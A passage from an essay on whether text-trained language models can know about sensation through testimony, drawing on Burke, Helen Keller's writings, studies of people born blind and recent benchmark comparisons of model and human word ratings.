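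By learning to predict text, a model may recover some information about the people who wrote it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an argument for this by Jacob Andreas. The training text as a whole is full of contradictions, but a single document usually reflects one person's fairly consistent view. An efficient way to predict the document is to infer what its author knows, believes and intends, just as it is easier to continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 by noticing that the numbers are prime than by memorizing the series. A network that can continue both an astronomer's essay and a flat-earther's has probably learned that their authors disagree.

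*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies. It treats everything people write as samples that depend on what they have collectively sensed and done, so a network that learns to model the text indirectly models the world they encountered. Some evidence suggests that this can happen on a small scale. Researchers trained a network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the moves it predicted changed as well.

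Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, accepts the Othello result but thinks it is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas most written records leave out a great deal. He concludes that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". People have spent centuries telling one another things, checking them and correcting mistakes, and the model benefits from the effects of this on their writing. But it was never a hearer who could object or a speaker who took responsibility. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a similar point about a classroom. A model learns from the patterns of language in which people explain things and correct one another, without acquiring the teacher's experience or the student's insight.

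The value of what a model inherits from human writing depends on what the writers were correcting for. Reynolds notes that a large body of propaganda can affect a model as lastingly as a large body of careful measurement, even though propagandists revise their work to persuade readers rather than to be accurate. He also discusses a thought experiment by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which a man named Izzy lives from birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber, with a text screen as his only contact with the world. They argue that Izzy's words can refer to real things. Reynolds doesn't dispute this, but he points out that if everyone who writes to Izzy makes the same mistake, Izzy has no way of finding out.

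Training text contains a great deal of error and fiction, most of it unlabelled. Fricker argues in *Unreliable Testimony* that a hearer who might easily come across false reports forms reliable beliefs only if she has an effective filter against believing them. The filter doesn't have to be conscious, so a language model could in principle have one. Learning to predict text supplies part of it, because fairy tales and encyclopedia articles continue differently and the network has to tell them apart. But if most writers make the same mistake, the best prediction repeats it. Later training can partly correct this. If software checks the model's answers, training rewards correct ones, to the extent that the software can detect them. But Reynolds warns that when people rate the answers, training rewards whatever the raters approve of, which may be flattery.

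A message or document that a user gives to a finished model is much more like ordinary testimony, because it usually comes from an identifiable source whose reliability the model can assess. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested how much six models believed informants with different track records. Five of them treated a good record on one natural matter, such as the level of a river, as a reason to believe the informant about other natural causes, but not about spirits. This is fairly discriminating, and rather like what Fricker expects of a sensible adult.

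Training is more like the early childhood that Reid and Fricker describe, when a person learns a language and a picture of the world from people she is in no position to doubt. Philosophers generally accept that children come to know things this way without consciously deciding to trust anyone, so the lack of such a decision is not a good reason to deny that models do too. A better reason is that children, unlike models, can also look, touch and taste, and can sometimes discover that the adults are wrong.

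### The smell of a harbour town

Suppose the old quarter of a harbour town smells of roasting coffee when the wind is from the south. A woman who lives there mentions this to a travel writer. He has a cold and can't smell anything, but he has good reason to believe her, and he puts it in his guidebook. Years later, developers train a language model on text that includes the guidebook. Someone planning a visit asks the model what the old quarter smells like, and it replies that the quarter smells of coffee when the wind is from the south.

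The resident knows this because she has smelled it. On Fricker's view, the travel writer and his readers know it too, since the chain of testimony goes back to someone who knew it by some means other than testimony. Whether the model knows it depends partly on whether models have beliefs. The stranger may still come to know it from the model, as Stella's pupils do from Stella, if the answer is reliable and not just correct by luck.

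The model's correct answer could easily be lucky. Suppose a popular novel wrongly gives the old quarter a smell of tar, and the model would have said "tar" if the stranger had worded his question slightly differently. The stranger would then be like Pierre, a visitor to Chicago in another of Lackey's examples, who asks the nearest passer-by for directions and gets the right answer, though everyone else in the area is a liar or incompetent. Lackey says that Pierre doesn't gain knowledge, even though the woman he asked knew the way.

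Suppose twenty websites also mention the coffee. This is excellent evidence if the writers all smelled it for themselves, but it adds nothing if they all copied the guidebook. A careful reader could compare the dates and wording to judge which happened. Either way, the model will probably have learned the claim more firmly, but it may have no record of where it came from. Reynolds expects models trained on text to preserve general patterns better than particular sources, and therefore to invent quotations and references. If the stranger asks which guidebook mentioned the coffee, he may get a plausible title for a book that doesn't exist.

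The model does better with explanations. Suppose it also reads in the guidebook that the smell comes from a roastery on the harbour, which closes on Sundays. It can work out that the old quarter won't smell of coffee on a Sunday, or when the wind is from the north, even if nobody has written this down. It could write a story in which a character wakes up, smells only the sea and realises it is Sunday. Hills counts these among the abilities that make up understanding, and the model has them, at least for wind and coffee, without what-it-is-like knowledge of the smell.

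If the guidebook calls the smell lovely, the model can report that people find it lovely. If the model writes "I love that smell", the statement isn't based on anything it has smelled. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies two conditions from the theory of testimony to such statements: the words must refer to the state they seem to describe, and that state must have caused them. She followed two families of open models through their training and found that the stock wording models use to deny having minds was almost absent from the main body of training text but common in the small set of example conversations that developers used later. What the finished models wrote about themselves depended on how the question was framed, not on what state they were in.

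Finally, suppose the roastery shuts down for good. The resident notices within a day or two, and the travel writer can correct his next edition. The model goes on mentioning coffee unless it can search for recent news or someone tells it about the closure. If the stranger visits the town and reports back, the model can accept the correction and use it for the rest of the conversation. But unless it can store what he said, it will mention the coffee again to the next person who asks.

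## Blind and deafblind writers on things they never saw

The travel writer with a cold had smelled coffee on other days, so he knew what he was passing on. Someone blind since birth or infancy has no such memories of colour. Her knowledge of sunsets has to come from other people's words, her other senses or her own reasoning. If she can still write something new and good about sunsets, then one or both of the first two steps of the argument from experience are in doubt, at least for sight.

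### Burke on a poet and a professor

Edmund Burke discussed two blind men in *Examples that Words May Affect Without Raising Images*, a section of his 1757 treatise on the sublime and the beautiful. Burke called the poet Thomas Blacklock "blind from his birth" and thought few people with perfect sight could describe visible things with more spirit and accuracy. Nicholas Saunderson, a professor of mathematics at Cambridge, gave excellent lectures on light and colour, teaching his students the theory of ideas he lacked himself.

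Burke concluded that someone can take in words with no idea of the things they stand for and still give them back to others "combined in a new way, and with great propriety, energy and instruction". Critics say something similar about language models, but without the praise.

Burke also explained how Saunderson managed it. Light of different colours bends by different amounts when it passes through a prism, and Saunderson could attach a greater or lesser degree of bending to each of the words "red", "green" and "blue". Once other people had told him how else the colours agree or differ, he could reason with the words as easily as if he had seen the colours. He could work out what followed from other people's observations, but Burke admitted that he "could make no new discoveries in the way of experiment".

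Joseph Spence, who wrote a preface to Blacklock's poems, blamed some of their faults on his blindness. Burke replied that sighted writers, including better ones than Blacklock, make the same mistakes and worse. He didn't think poets or their readers picture much of what the words describe. People understand "I shall go to Italy next summer" without imagining the speaker on a horse or in a carriage. Homer conveys Helen's beauty through what the old men of Troy say when they see her, without describing any of her features. Burke thought poetry should show how things affect someone's mind, and that painting is better at exact description.

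Burke relied on introspection here, and people differ a good deal in how vividly they picture things. His theory explains why blindness might handicap a poet less than one would expect. But it also makes feeling more important, and Burke insisted that Blacklock was as moved by his own descriptions as any reader could be. A defender of the argument from experience can therefore accept everything Burke wrote about Blacklock and reply that the emotion in the poems was first-hand. Burke also exaggerated when he claimed that the things Blacklock described were no more to him than "a bare sound". A blind man can feel the sun and walk up hills, so only light and colour were mere words to Blacklock.

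### The "Frost King"

Helen Keller, born in Alabama in 1880, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. In March 1887 a teacher, Anne Sullivan, began to teach her language by spelling words into her hand. In the autumn of 1891 Keller wrote a story, "The Frost King", as a birthday present for Michael Anagnos, the director of the Perkins Institution, a school for the blind in Boston. In the story, King Frost's idle fairies hide his jars of jewels in a forest, and the sun melts the jewels over the leaves, which is why leaves turn red and gold in autumn.

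The story appeared in print in January 1892. A newspaper soon pointed out that it closely resembled "The Frost Fairies", from a children's book Margaret Canby had published seven years before Keller was born. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Chapter V*, on Keller's literary style, gives both stories in full, along with Sullivan's account of what she found out. The plots are the same, and in both stories the painted trees are "beautiful enough to comfort us for the flight of summer". Keller's additions include a palace of ice guarded by twelve white bears.

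Keller had no memory of the book, and Sullivan had never heard of it. Sullivan learned that a friend, Mrs Hopkins, had owned a copy and had read to Keller from it in the summer of 1888, when Keller had known any language for little more than a year. A "dream" about kissing rosebuds, which Keller described in a letter in 1890, turned out to follow another story in the same book. In January 1892 Keller wrote in her diary, "I thought everybody had the same thought about the leaves". When Sullivan read Canby's stories to her that March, Keller recognised them as her own and couldn't understand how they had been published before she was born.

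Bresnahan's *An Inexhaustible Ocean of Likenesses* (2021) reports that Anagnos and his colleagues investigated and decided that Keller had unknowingly kept a faint memory of Canby's story. Canby called "The Frost King" a wonderful feat of memory and thought that some of the additions improved on her version. Anagnos later called Keller "a living lie", according to The Nation's *Written in Memory*.

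"The Frost King" fails the test of independence because Keller would not have written it without Canby's story. Her sincerity doesn't change that, just as a passage reproduced by a language model wouldn't become independent because the model had no record of its source. But the affair is poor evidence about blindness, since sighted children can also mistake a remembered story for an invented one, and Keller borrowed mostly plot and phrasing.

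Sullivan did connect borrowing with blindness in another case. While she and Keller were picking wild flowers in Alabama, Keller exclaimed that the mountains were crowding around the springs to look at their own reflections. Sullivan never found a source for this, but she was sure one existed because she thought a person without sight could hardly have originated the idea. This assumes what is in dispute. A girl who knew that water reflects, that people like to look at themselves and that there were mountains all around her could have put these together. She may have got the sentence from a book, but her blindness is a weak reason to think so.

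After the scandal, Keller was afraid that nothing she wrote was her own. She explained in her autobiography that what she read became "the very substance and texture of my mind". When the autobiography came out in 1903, Mark Twain wrote to reassure her that "substantially all ideas are second-hand" and come from a million outside sources, whether people know it or not. Popova's *Alexander Graham Bell on Originality, Plagiarism, Language, and Education* quotes Twain's letter and one that Bell, the inventor of the telephone and a teacher of the deaf, sent to Sullivan that April. Bell argued that every child copies phrases from other people. Most children pick them up from speech that nobody writes down, so nobody can detect the copying, whereas Keller got hers largely from books.

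Bell's point is a good one. Keller's early writing may look more derivative than other children's simply because its sources are easier to find. Twain's line is also a fair answer to the charge of plagiarism, but not to the other complaint against Keller, that she couldn't know what she was describing. Twain may have got his ideas from a million sources, but he had also piloted steamboats on the Mississippi before he wrote about it.

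### Keller and her critics

Readers of the autobiography objected to Keller's descriptions of calm, beautiful water and a cloud changing colour at sunset. The psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who had been blind since he was eleven, later made the harshest version of this complaint. He diagnosed Keller with "word-mindedness" and called her education "a birthright sold for a mess of verbiage". Psychologists also call this tendency "verbalism". *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* (Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues, 2012) uses that term for blind people's references to visual attributes. Cutsforth was partly objecting on blind people's behalf. He thought their teachers trained them to describe the world as sighted people know it, when they had good experiences of their own.

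Keller had already answered earlier critics of this kind in *The World I Live In* (1908). The two sides argued roughly as follows.

| The critics | Keller |
|---|---|
| Words such as "crimson" get their meaning from sight. | Touch, smell and taste can supply part of the meaning by analogy. |
| Keller couldn't see or hear, so she took her descriptions from authors who could. | Everyone depends on imagination for most of what they know about the world. |
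| It is false of her to write "I see" or "I hear". | "I feel" is just as much a convention, and the language has no other words for her to use. |
| She has no right to talk about skies and birdsong. | A poor man may talk about mansions, and people may read about Paris without going there. |

Keller worked out careful analogies between smell and sight. She reasoned that scarlet differs from crimson much as the smell of an orange differs from that of a grapefruit. She understood what a shade is because the roses near her all smelled of rose, but not quite alike. She could smell a tree from some way off, so it made sense to her that other people could see one without touching it. Library of America recounts that when a proofreader queried her statement that she had gone "to see" someone, she pointed out that he would have accepted "visit", which comes from a Latin word for seeing.

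The psychologist and philosopher William James was impressed, and wrote to Keller in December 1908 that sensations make up a fairly small part of anyone's mental world and that the relations between things matter more. He thought everyone's dealings with what is remote or hidden are "mostly verbal", so it was no paradox that her world was so like his. The New York Review of Books has quoted these letters.

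James was right about how much of the world people know only through words, but Keller's analogies have a limit that he didn't mention. She could understand from the smells of an orange and a grapefruit that scarlet and crimson are different but closely related, but the same comparison would fit two neighbouring blues equally well. She could learn from it how colours are arranged, but not how any of them looks. In Cath's terms, this is bronze knowledge, with perhaps a trace of silver if a difference between smells feels at all like a difference between colours. Keller didn't really claim more. She wrote that she could guess the meaning of such words "only from analogy and fancy" and that this hazardous game was half the delight of daily life.

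The critics had a weaker case when they treated *all* her knowledge as second-hand. In a hotel dining room, she could tell through the floor that one waiter was walking in time to the band while another rushed about to his own rhythm. She had felt lions roar. On a walk towards a wood she loved, she noticed a disturbing smell, then a measured jar and a dull thunder, and knew that men were cutting down the trees. When she got there, she reached for the pines and felt raw, moist stumps.

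These passages are more original than her sunsets. Hundreds of writers had already described clouds changing colour, and most of them had seen it happen, but hardly any could have written about the waiters. This gives some support to Cutsforth and to a modest version of step 1, that first-hand experience makes original work more likely. It doesn't support the strict version. Keller's book includes a sonnet by Clarence Hawkes, blind since childhood, in which a mountain is "the first dim outline of God's plan". She remarked that the wonder was the thought itself, not the fact that a blind man had had it.

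### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke supposed that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact but might think yellow was a texture. Psychologists have since found that people born blind know a good deal more about color than he thought.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. In the main task, participants sorted the names of 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. The researchers recorded how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, then correlated the groups' results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The correlation between blind and sighted people was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants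 made separate piles for colours such as white, pink, and black-and-white, but the blind group's sorting showed no such pattern.

This is surprising because colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. When sighted participants labelled their piles, they used much the same short labels for colours but long, varied descriptions for shapes. If blind people mainly learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but can't infer that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a bear.

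The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, 65% of the sighted group chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind group chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants said sharks have scales, compared with a fifth of the sighted, and sharks do have scales, though they are too fine to see easily.

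Finer details were harder to infer. Both groups knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently ranked bears above cows. The poor result on colour has another possible explanation, which goes back to Locke. Blind people can relate descriptions of shape and texture to things they remember feeling, but they have no memory of colour to draw on. Kim and colleagues couldn't rule this out. In a published reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that the way sighted people talk doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

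Kim and others at Johns Hopkins University then tested what people know about *why* things have their colours. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study, which compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. When asked for a common colour of bananas, only half of the blind participants answered yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted participants. But the groups agreed about which things come in consistent colours. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and thought two books were less likely to.

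The two groups also agreed about invented objects, for which neither could rely on memory. The researchers asked them to imagine discovering a remote island whose people used unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that supplied power and yellow devices that sprayed odourless chemicals, and to judge how likely the next one of each kind was to have the same colour. When explaining why things like stop signs have their colours, about half of each group mentioned convention, and about a quarter mentioned making the object easier to see. A person can evidently understand why objects have the colours they do without knowing that bananas are yellow.

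In a similar experiment, reported in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Both groups expected more colours in a fairy-tale book than in an instruction manual. A sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. On average, each blind participant's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people.

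Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a text-only version of GPT-4, whose estimates had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of individuals in either group. It also predicted that the fairy-tale book would be more colourful. Its explanation of its answer about instruction manuals began with "Most I've seen". This is a much purer case of verbalism than anything in Keller, who could read a manual by touch.

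People born blind also pick up associations that seem to depend on seeing. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age agree that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. But someone can know an object's colour without making much use of it in their thinking. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

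Brain imaging suggests that some of the organisation of this knowledge doesn't depend on sight. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that people born blind have brain networks specialised for living things, even though they judged the similarities between birds differently from sighted people. The study compared animals with places, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for colour. Even if blind and sighted people stored facts about colour in the same region, it wouldn't follow that a blind person knew what yellow looks like. The behavioural experiments didn't test for that knowledge either, and there is no reason to think that any of the blind participants had it. The results of those experiments count against step 2 only if step 2 covers facts about how things look.

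### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Nation asks whether Keller's education amounted to a program for an artificial intelligence, designed to memorise and generate language. In one of its examples, from her early lessons, Keller's mother told her that her grandfather was dead, and Keller asked whether her father had shot him and said she would eat him for dinner. The magazine says such slips sound more like program errors than a child's fumbling. But Sullivan explained that Keller knew about death only from the partridges and deer her father shot for the table. Keller had generalised from her own experience, which a program trained only on text can't do.

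Keller also had feelings before she had words for them. She told James she remembered hunting for good things to eat before Sullivan came and crying when she didn't find any, although she couldn't recall the disappointment itself. In Keller's early lessons, Sullivan attached printed words to the furniture and introduced new words when events called for them. Bresnahan contrasts this with the education of Laura Bridgman, an earlier deafblind pupil, whose teacher drilled her in vocabulary and sentence structure apart from daily life. Bridgman sometimes stopped reading a sentence when she reached its first object. Language models begin with words alone and don't have this problem, so fluency doesn't require Sullivan's method. Their fluency doesn't settle whether a model's words mean as much to it as Keller's did to her.

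The comparison between people born blind and language models holds up best for inference. People born blind work out how unfamiliar things probably look from what those things are and what they are for, and nobody would call this mere repetition. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the same sort of inference in a language model just because it has never seen anything. People and models may still make these inferences differently. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has learned anything like a theory of why objects have many colours or few, because it has read so much that it could rely on memory far more than a person can.

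Blacklock wrote without sight and Keller without sight or hearing, but their examples don't show that a writer could do without every sense. Keller once lost her sense of smell for a few days and found that she would still have a considerable part of the world without it. She thought differently about losing all her remaining senses. Without touch, taste and smell, she wrote, she would have to take her idea of the universe "wholly from others", and the things she loved would become "formless, dead things". She was guessing, since nobody has ever lived like that and reported back, but she did depend on touch even for the words that critics called second-hand, which reached her through her palm.

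## What language models learn about sensation and feeling

Helen Keller could only guess what it would be like to take her whole idea of the universe from others. A language model trained only on text learns everything from other people's words, which makes it a good test of how much can be learned that way. Researchers can't check directly whether it has learned how a rose smells, but they can give it questions that psychologists have already asked thousands of people and compare the answers.

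### Rating words by sense and movement

Psychologists publish tables of such answers, called norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant they are or how easy to picture. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word names through each of six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside their bodies. They also rated how much they experience it by acting with each of five body parts, such as the hands or torso. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) took about 4,442 words that appear in both tables and had four models rate them in the same way. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all in versions from 2023 or soon after.

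To compare a model with people on smell, for example, the researchers ranked the words by people's average ratings and by the model's, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 again means perfect agreement. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for pleasantness but only 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm.

People disagree about these things too, so the researchers also looked at whether each model agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another. They found no good evidence of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on qualities that don't involve a particular sense or movement, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of the sense and movement cases involved GPT-4. On sight and touch, GPT-4 agreed with individual people somewhat better than they agreed with one another. This may be because a model that learns from a great many writers learns something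 like their average opinion, and an average of many opinions usually agrees with each person better than two people agree with each other.

Ranking words on one quality at a time can miss how the qualities combine. Pasta and roses both have strong smells, but pasta is more similar to noodles when taste and appearance are included. When Xu and colleagues compared whole patterns of ratings, OpenAI's models did almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensory qualities and much worse on movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

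Two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most where people's ratings were closely related to their ratings for sight, and this relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement. For Google's pair of models, it accounted for about 26%. Touch also benefited, presumably because people can often see that something is rough or soft. But images can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in other ways too, and GPT-4 also caught up with people on taste, which has almost no relation to sight in the ratings.

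Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people seldom write about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends on actually moving. The first explanation is plausible, since novelists describe what a character saw far more often than how she moved her torso.

### Colours for lions, love and mathematics

Keller used a difference between two smells to understand how scarlet can differ from crimson. Language models can likewise learn something about how colours are related from text alone. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that the relationships between colour words in early language models partly matched how people see the colours, and that the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. Even simple counts of which words occur together captured some of this structure.

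*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) makes a much more detailed comparison, using several hundred American students' ratings of how strongly they associated 71 colours with 70 concepts, including carrots, lions, love and "beside". The students saw each colour as a square, while GPT-4 got only its web colour code, such as #FFFFFF for white. GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 with the students', compared with 0.93 between one half of the students and the other. When the researchers gave a version of GPT-4 that accepts images both the code and a picture of the square, the correlation rose to 0.80.

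GPT-4 did well at rating which colours go with "lion", "peach" and "love", and badly with "bird" and "greed". Its success depended on whether people link the concept to a few particular colours, as they do with love, and not on whether the concept is abstract. Birds, for example, are concrete but come in many colours. The version that accepts images also failed on "beside", rating every colour zero.

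The researchers then used GPT-4's ratings to choose colours for bar charts, and asked 93 students to guess which bar stood for which word. The students were right 81% of the time, compared with 66% in an earlier study that used people's ratings to choose the colours. The difference probably overstates GPT-4's advantage, because the students in the earlier study took part online during the first months of the pandemic and may have paid less attention.

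Mukherjee and colleagues point out that web pages mix ordinary sentences with the code that tells a browser what to display, including colours. If a designer makes the headings orange on a page about autumn, a model that trains on the page can learn to connect autumn with orange, even though nobody wrote that autumn is orange. So even text contains traces of what people saw that they never meant to describe. Training on images seems to add to this. A small open model trained without images had a correlation with people of just under 0.4, and a closely matched version trained with images reached 0.50.

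Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and their colleagues tested which colours people and GPT-3.5 associate with words that have no usual colour. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), they asked more than 500 men with normal colour vision and over 150 colourblind men to choose from a dozen colours for emotions, numbers, academic subjects and made-up words. They asked GPT-3.5 each question more than 100 times. For a typical word, 20% to 40% of the men in each group chose the same colour, compared with about 8% expected from random guessing. People tended to choose blue for mathematics, and GPT-3.5 did so even more consistently. For the nonsense word "gricker", people usually chose grey, whereas GPT-3.5 chose green.

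GPT-3.5 had more trouble with opposites. People most often chose pink as the opposite of mathematics, and GPT-3.5 chose purple. Guilbeault says people do well on such questions because they understand what an opposite colour is. But the opposite of blue on a traditional colour wheel is orange, so people's choice of pink may owe more to the convention of dressing baby boys in blue and baby girls in pink, which a model could learn from text.

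The researchers also asked about metaphors, some familiar, such as "on red alert", and some new. McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*, reports that the model could interpret "a very pink party", explaining that people associate pink with happiness, love and kindness. It failed more often on new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy". Professional painters interpreted these better than other people did, and were the most likely to explain their answers by what colours look like. This is some evidence that experience with colour helps people use colour words in new ways. However, painters also talk about colour more than most people, so they may have had more practice with the words.

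The colourblind men's answers were much closer to those of men with normal vision than to GPT-3.5's. *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* (Cognitive Science Society), the researchers' summary, takes the similarity between the two groups of men to suggest that people don't strictly need to see colour to understand language about it. Guilbeault draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Statistical or embodied?* (AIhub, 2026). He argues that colourblind people would resemble the model if they relied on word statistics, so they must be using other experience. His interpretation is more convincing, since colourblind people have emotions and can hear, and most of them confuse only certain colours. People born blind would have been a better test of what language alone can do.

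GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. Someone who knows that people go red with anger or embarrassment, and that burgundy is a dark red, can work out that a man who turned burgundy in a meeting was angry or embarrassed. Everything needed for that inference is in print, so a model that misses it may have a problem with reasoning rather than with colour.

### What comes to mind

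Researchers who ask how strongly a word relates to smell or emotion have already brought up the subject, which a poet would have to think of unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four things that come to mind for an abstract noun, a freer task taken from psychology.

The instructions use "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". The researchers had a model sort every answer into one of four categories, and checked a sample by hand. "Hug" counts as sensorimotor because people feel a hug with their bodies, "friends" as social, "joy" as an inner state, and "sun" as a verbal association because it has only a loose connection with sympathy. In the original study, ten people gave four answers for each word, making forty in total. Each model did the task ten times to produce the same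 number. If 16 of people's 40 answers for "sympathy" were inner states but only 4 of a model's were, the word's inner-state score would be 40% for people and 10% for the model.

One word is weak evidence, so the researchers calculated these percentages for 293 others. They left out "sympathy" because the models had seen that example. They then checked whether the words that scored high on inner states for people also scored high for the model. They repeated this for the other three categories and averaged the four correlations. The table shows this average for three leading models, and the share of all answers that fell into two of the categories.

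| | Inner states | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26% | about 0.97 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 45% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 48% | 0.26 |

Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, did best of the 21 models, with a correlation of about 0.38. Size didn't help, and one of the smallest models did better than all three in the table. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

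People in this study responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may have lowered the scores a little. But Chlapanis and colleagues got almost the same result from a second task, based on a study in English. In that task, each player writes five clues to help a partner guess a word. On 235 abstract words, the best model reached a correlation of 0.37, and people reached about 0.92. The models did better on concrete words, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53.

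The researchers tried several ways to close the gap. Asking the leading models for twelve answers instead of four made little difference to the share of inner states. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of helped Claude most, raising its correlation to 0.34. Combining the answers of all 21 models, to imitate a group of different people, gave 0.39. Part of the gap seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. With the same instructions, a Qwen model reached 0.45 before that training and 0.36 after it. This may be because developers reward assistants for being informative, and answering "joy" when asked about sympathy is not very informative.

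The researchers also told the three leading models to recall specific times they had personally encountered each thing, and to base their answers on those memories. Their answers became less like people's, and Gemini's correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.16. Unlike a person, a model has to invent such memories, and invented memories seem to be a worse guide to human associations than none at all.

### Unused knowledge or missing knowledge

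To test whether models that seldom mention feelings have also learned little about them, Chlapanis and colleagues gave the 21 models a rating test as well. The models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appear in both tests, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when they rated the words and only 32% when they listed associations.

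The researchers also examined two small models from Google's Gemma family using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. To find features connected with emotion, they gave the models sentences that were missing a final emotion word. In one, friends seem to have forgotten a birthday and then jump out of the dark, so the missing word is obviously "surprise". The researchers looked for features that became active just before the missing word, then checked which of them best matched people's ratings.

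The researchers then held such a feature at a high level in the smaller model while it did the listing task, and the share of inner states in its answers rose by about 9 percentage points. A social feature raised the share of social answers by about 15 points, and a sensory feature raised the share of sensorimotor answers by about 5. The features are not very precise, since some also respond to unrelated words, and the researchers treat the result mainly as a check that they had found the right features. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the model had no information about which words belong with feelings.

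*The Grounding Gap* therefore supports the view that models have information about emotion but don't use it as people do. The opposing view is that text never supplied the information. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people imagine physical events using their experience of seeing and moving, whereas language models have only words and symbols. It attributes models' mistakes about space and physical causes to this difference.

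Each view seems partly right. In the rating test, the strongest models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 to 0.89 for the five senses, although some small models scored below zero. This suggests that the sensory weakness Xu and colleagues found was largely limited to 2023 models. For movement, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12, and larger models were not consistently better. Any missing information is probably about movement.

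High ratings could also arise because the published norms were in the models' training data. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) uses an older, simpler kind of word statistics partly to avoid this problem. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* also relies on word statistics and finds that language alone can convey a surprising amount of perceptual information, so memorisation of the norms is unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

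But a model can contain information about a sensation without containing the sensation in any form. The Lancaster Norms record how strongly people smell a thing, not what it smells like. Cinnamon and diesel both smell strongly, so a model could rate both correctly without having learned that one smell belongs in a kitchen and the other in a garage. Models do learn this, because people write about kitchens and garages. Further questions could bring out finer distinctions, and a good model would get many of them right, but all of its answers would still describe how smells are related to one another and to other things. In Cath's terms this is bronze knowledge. The experiments show that text contains much more of it than critics of AI writing tend to assume, but they do not affect step 2 of the argument from experience, which concerns how things feel.

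The results matter more for how models write. If a user asks only for a poem about justice, a model that works as it does in the listing task will use words that often occur near "justice" and leave out what people feel when they are denied it. Asking what injustice feels like gives the model more to draw on. A person who has suffered an injustice would hardly need to be asked about the feeling. This is a real disadvantage for the model, but it comes from how the model tends to respond, and different training or a better request might remove it.

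Resemblance to people is also different from originality. A person who gave the four most common human answers for every word would score very well on Chlapanis and colleagues' measure, but their poems would probably be dull. A low score could in principle come from a strange and interesting mind, but these models' low scores came mostly from too many verbal associations, which are a less promising source of originality.

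### Why the scores don't settle whether anything is felt

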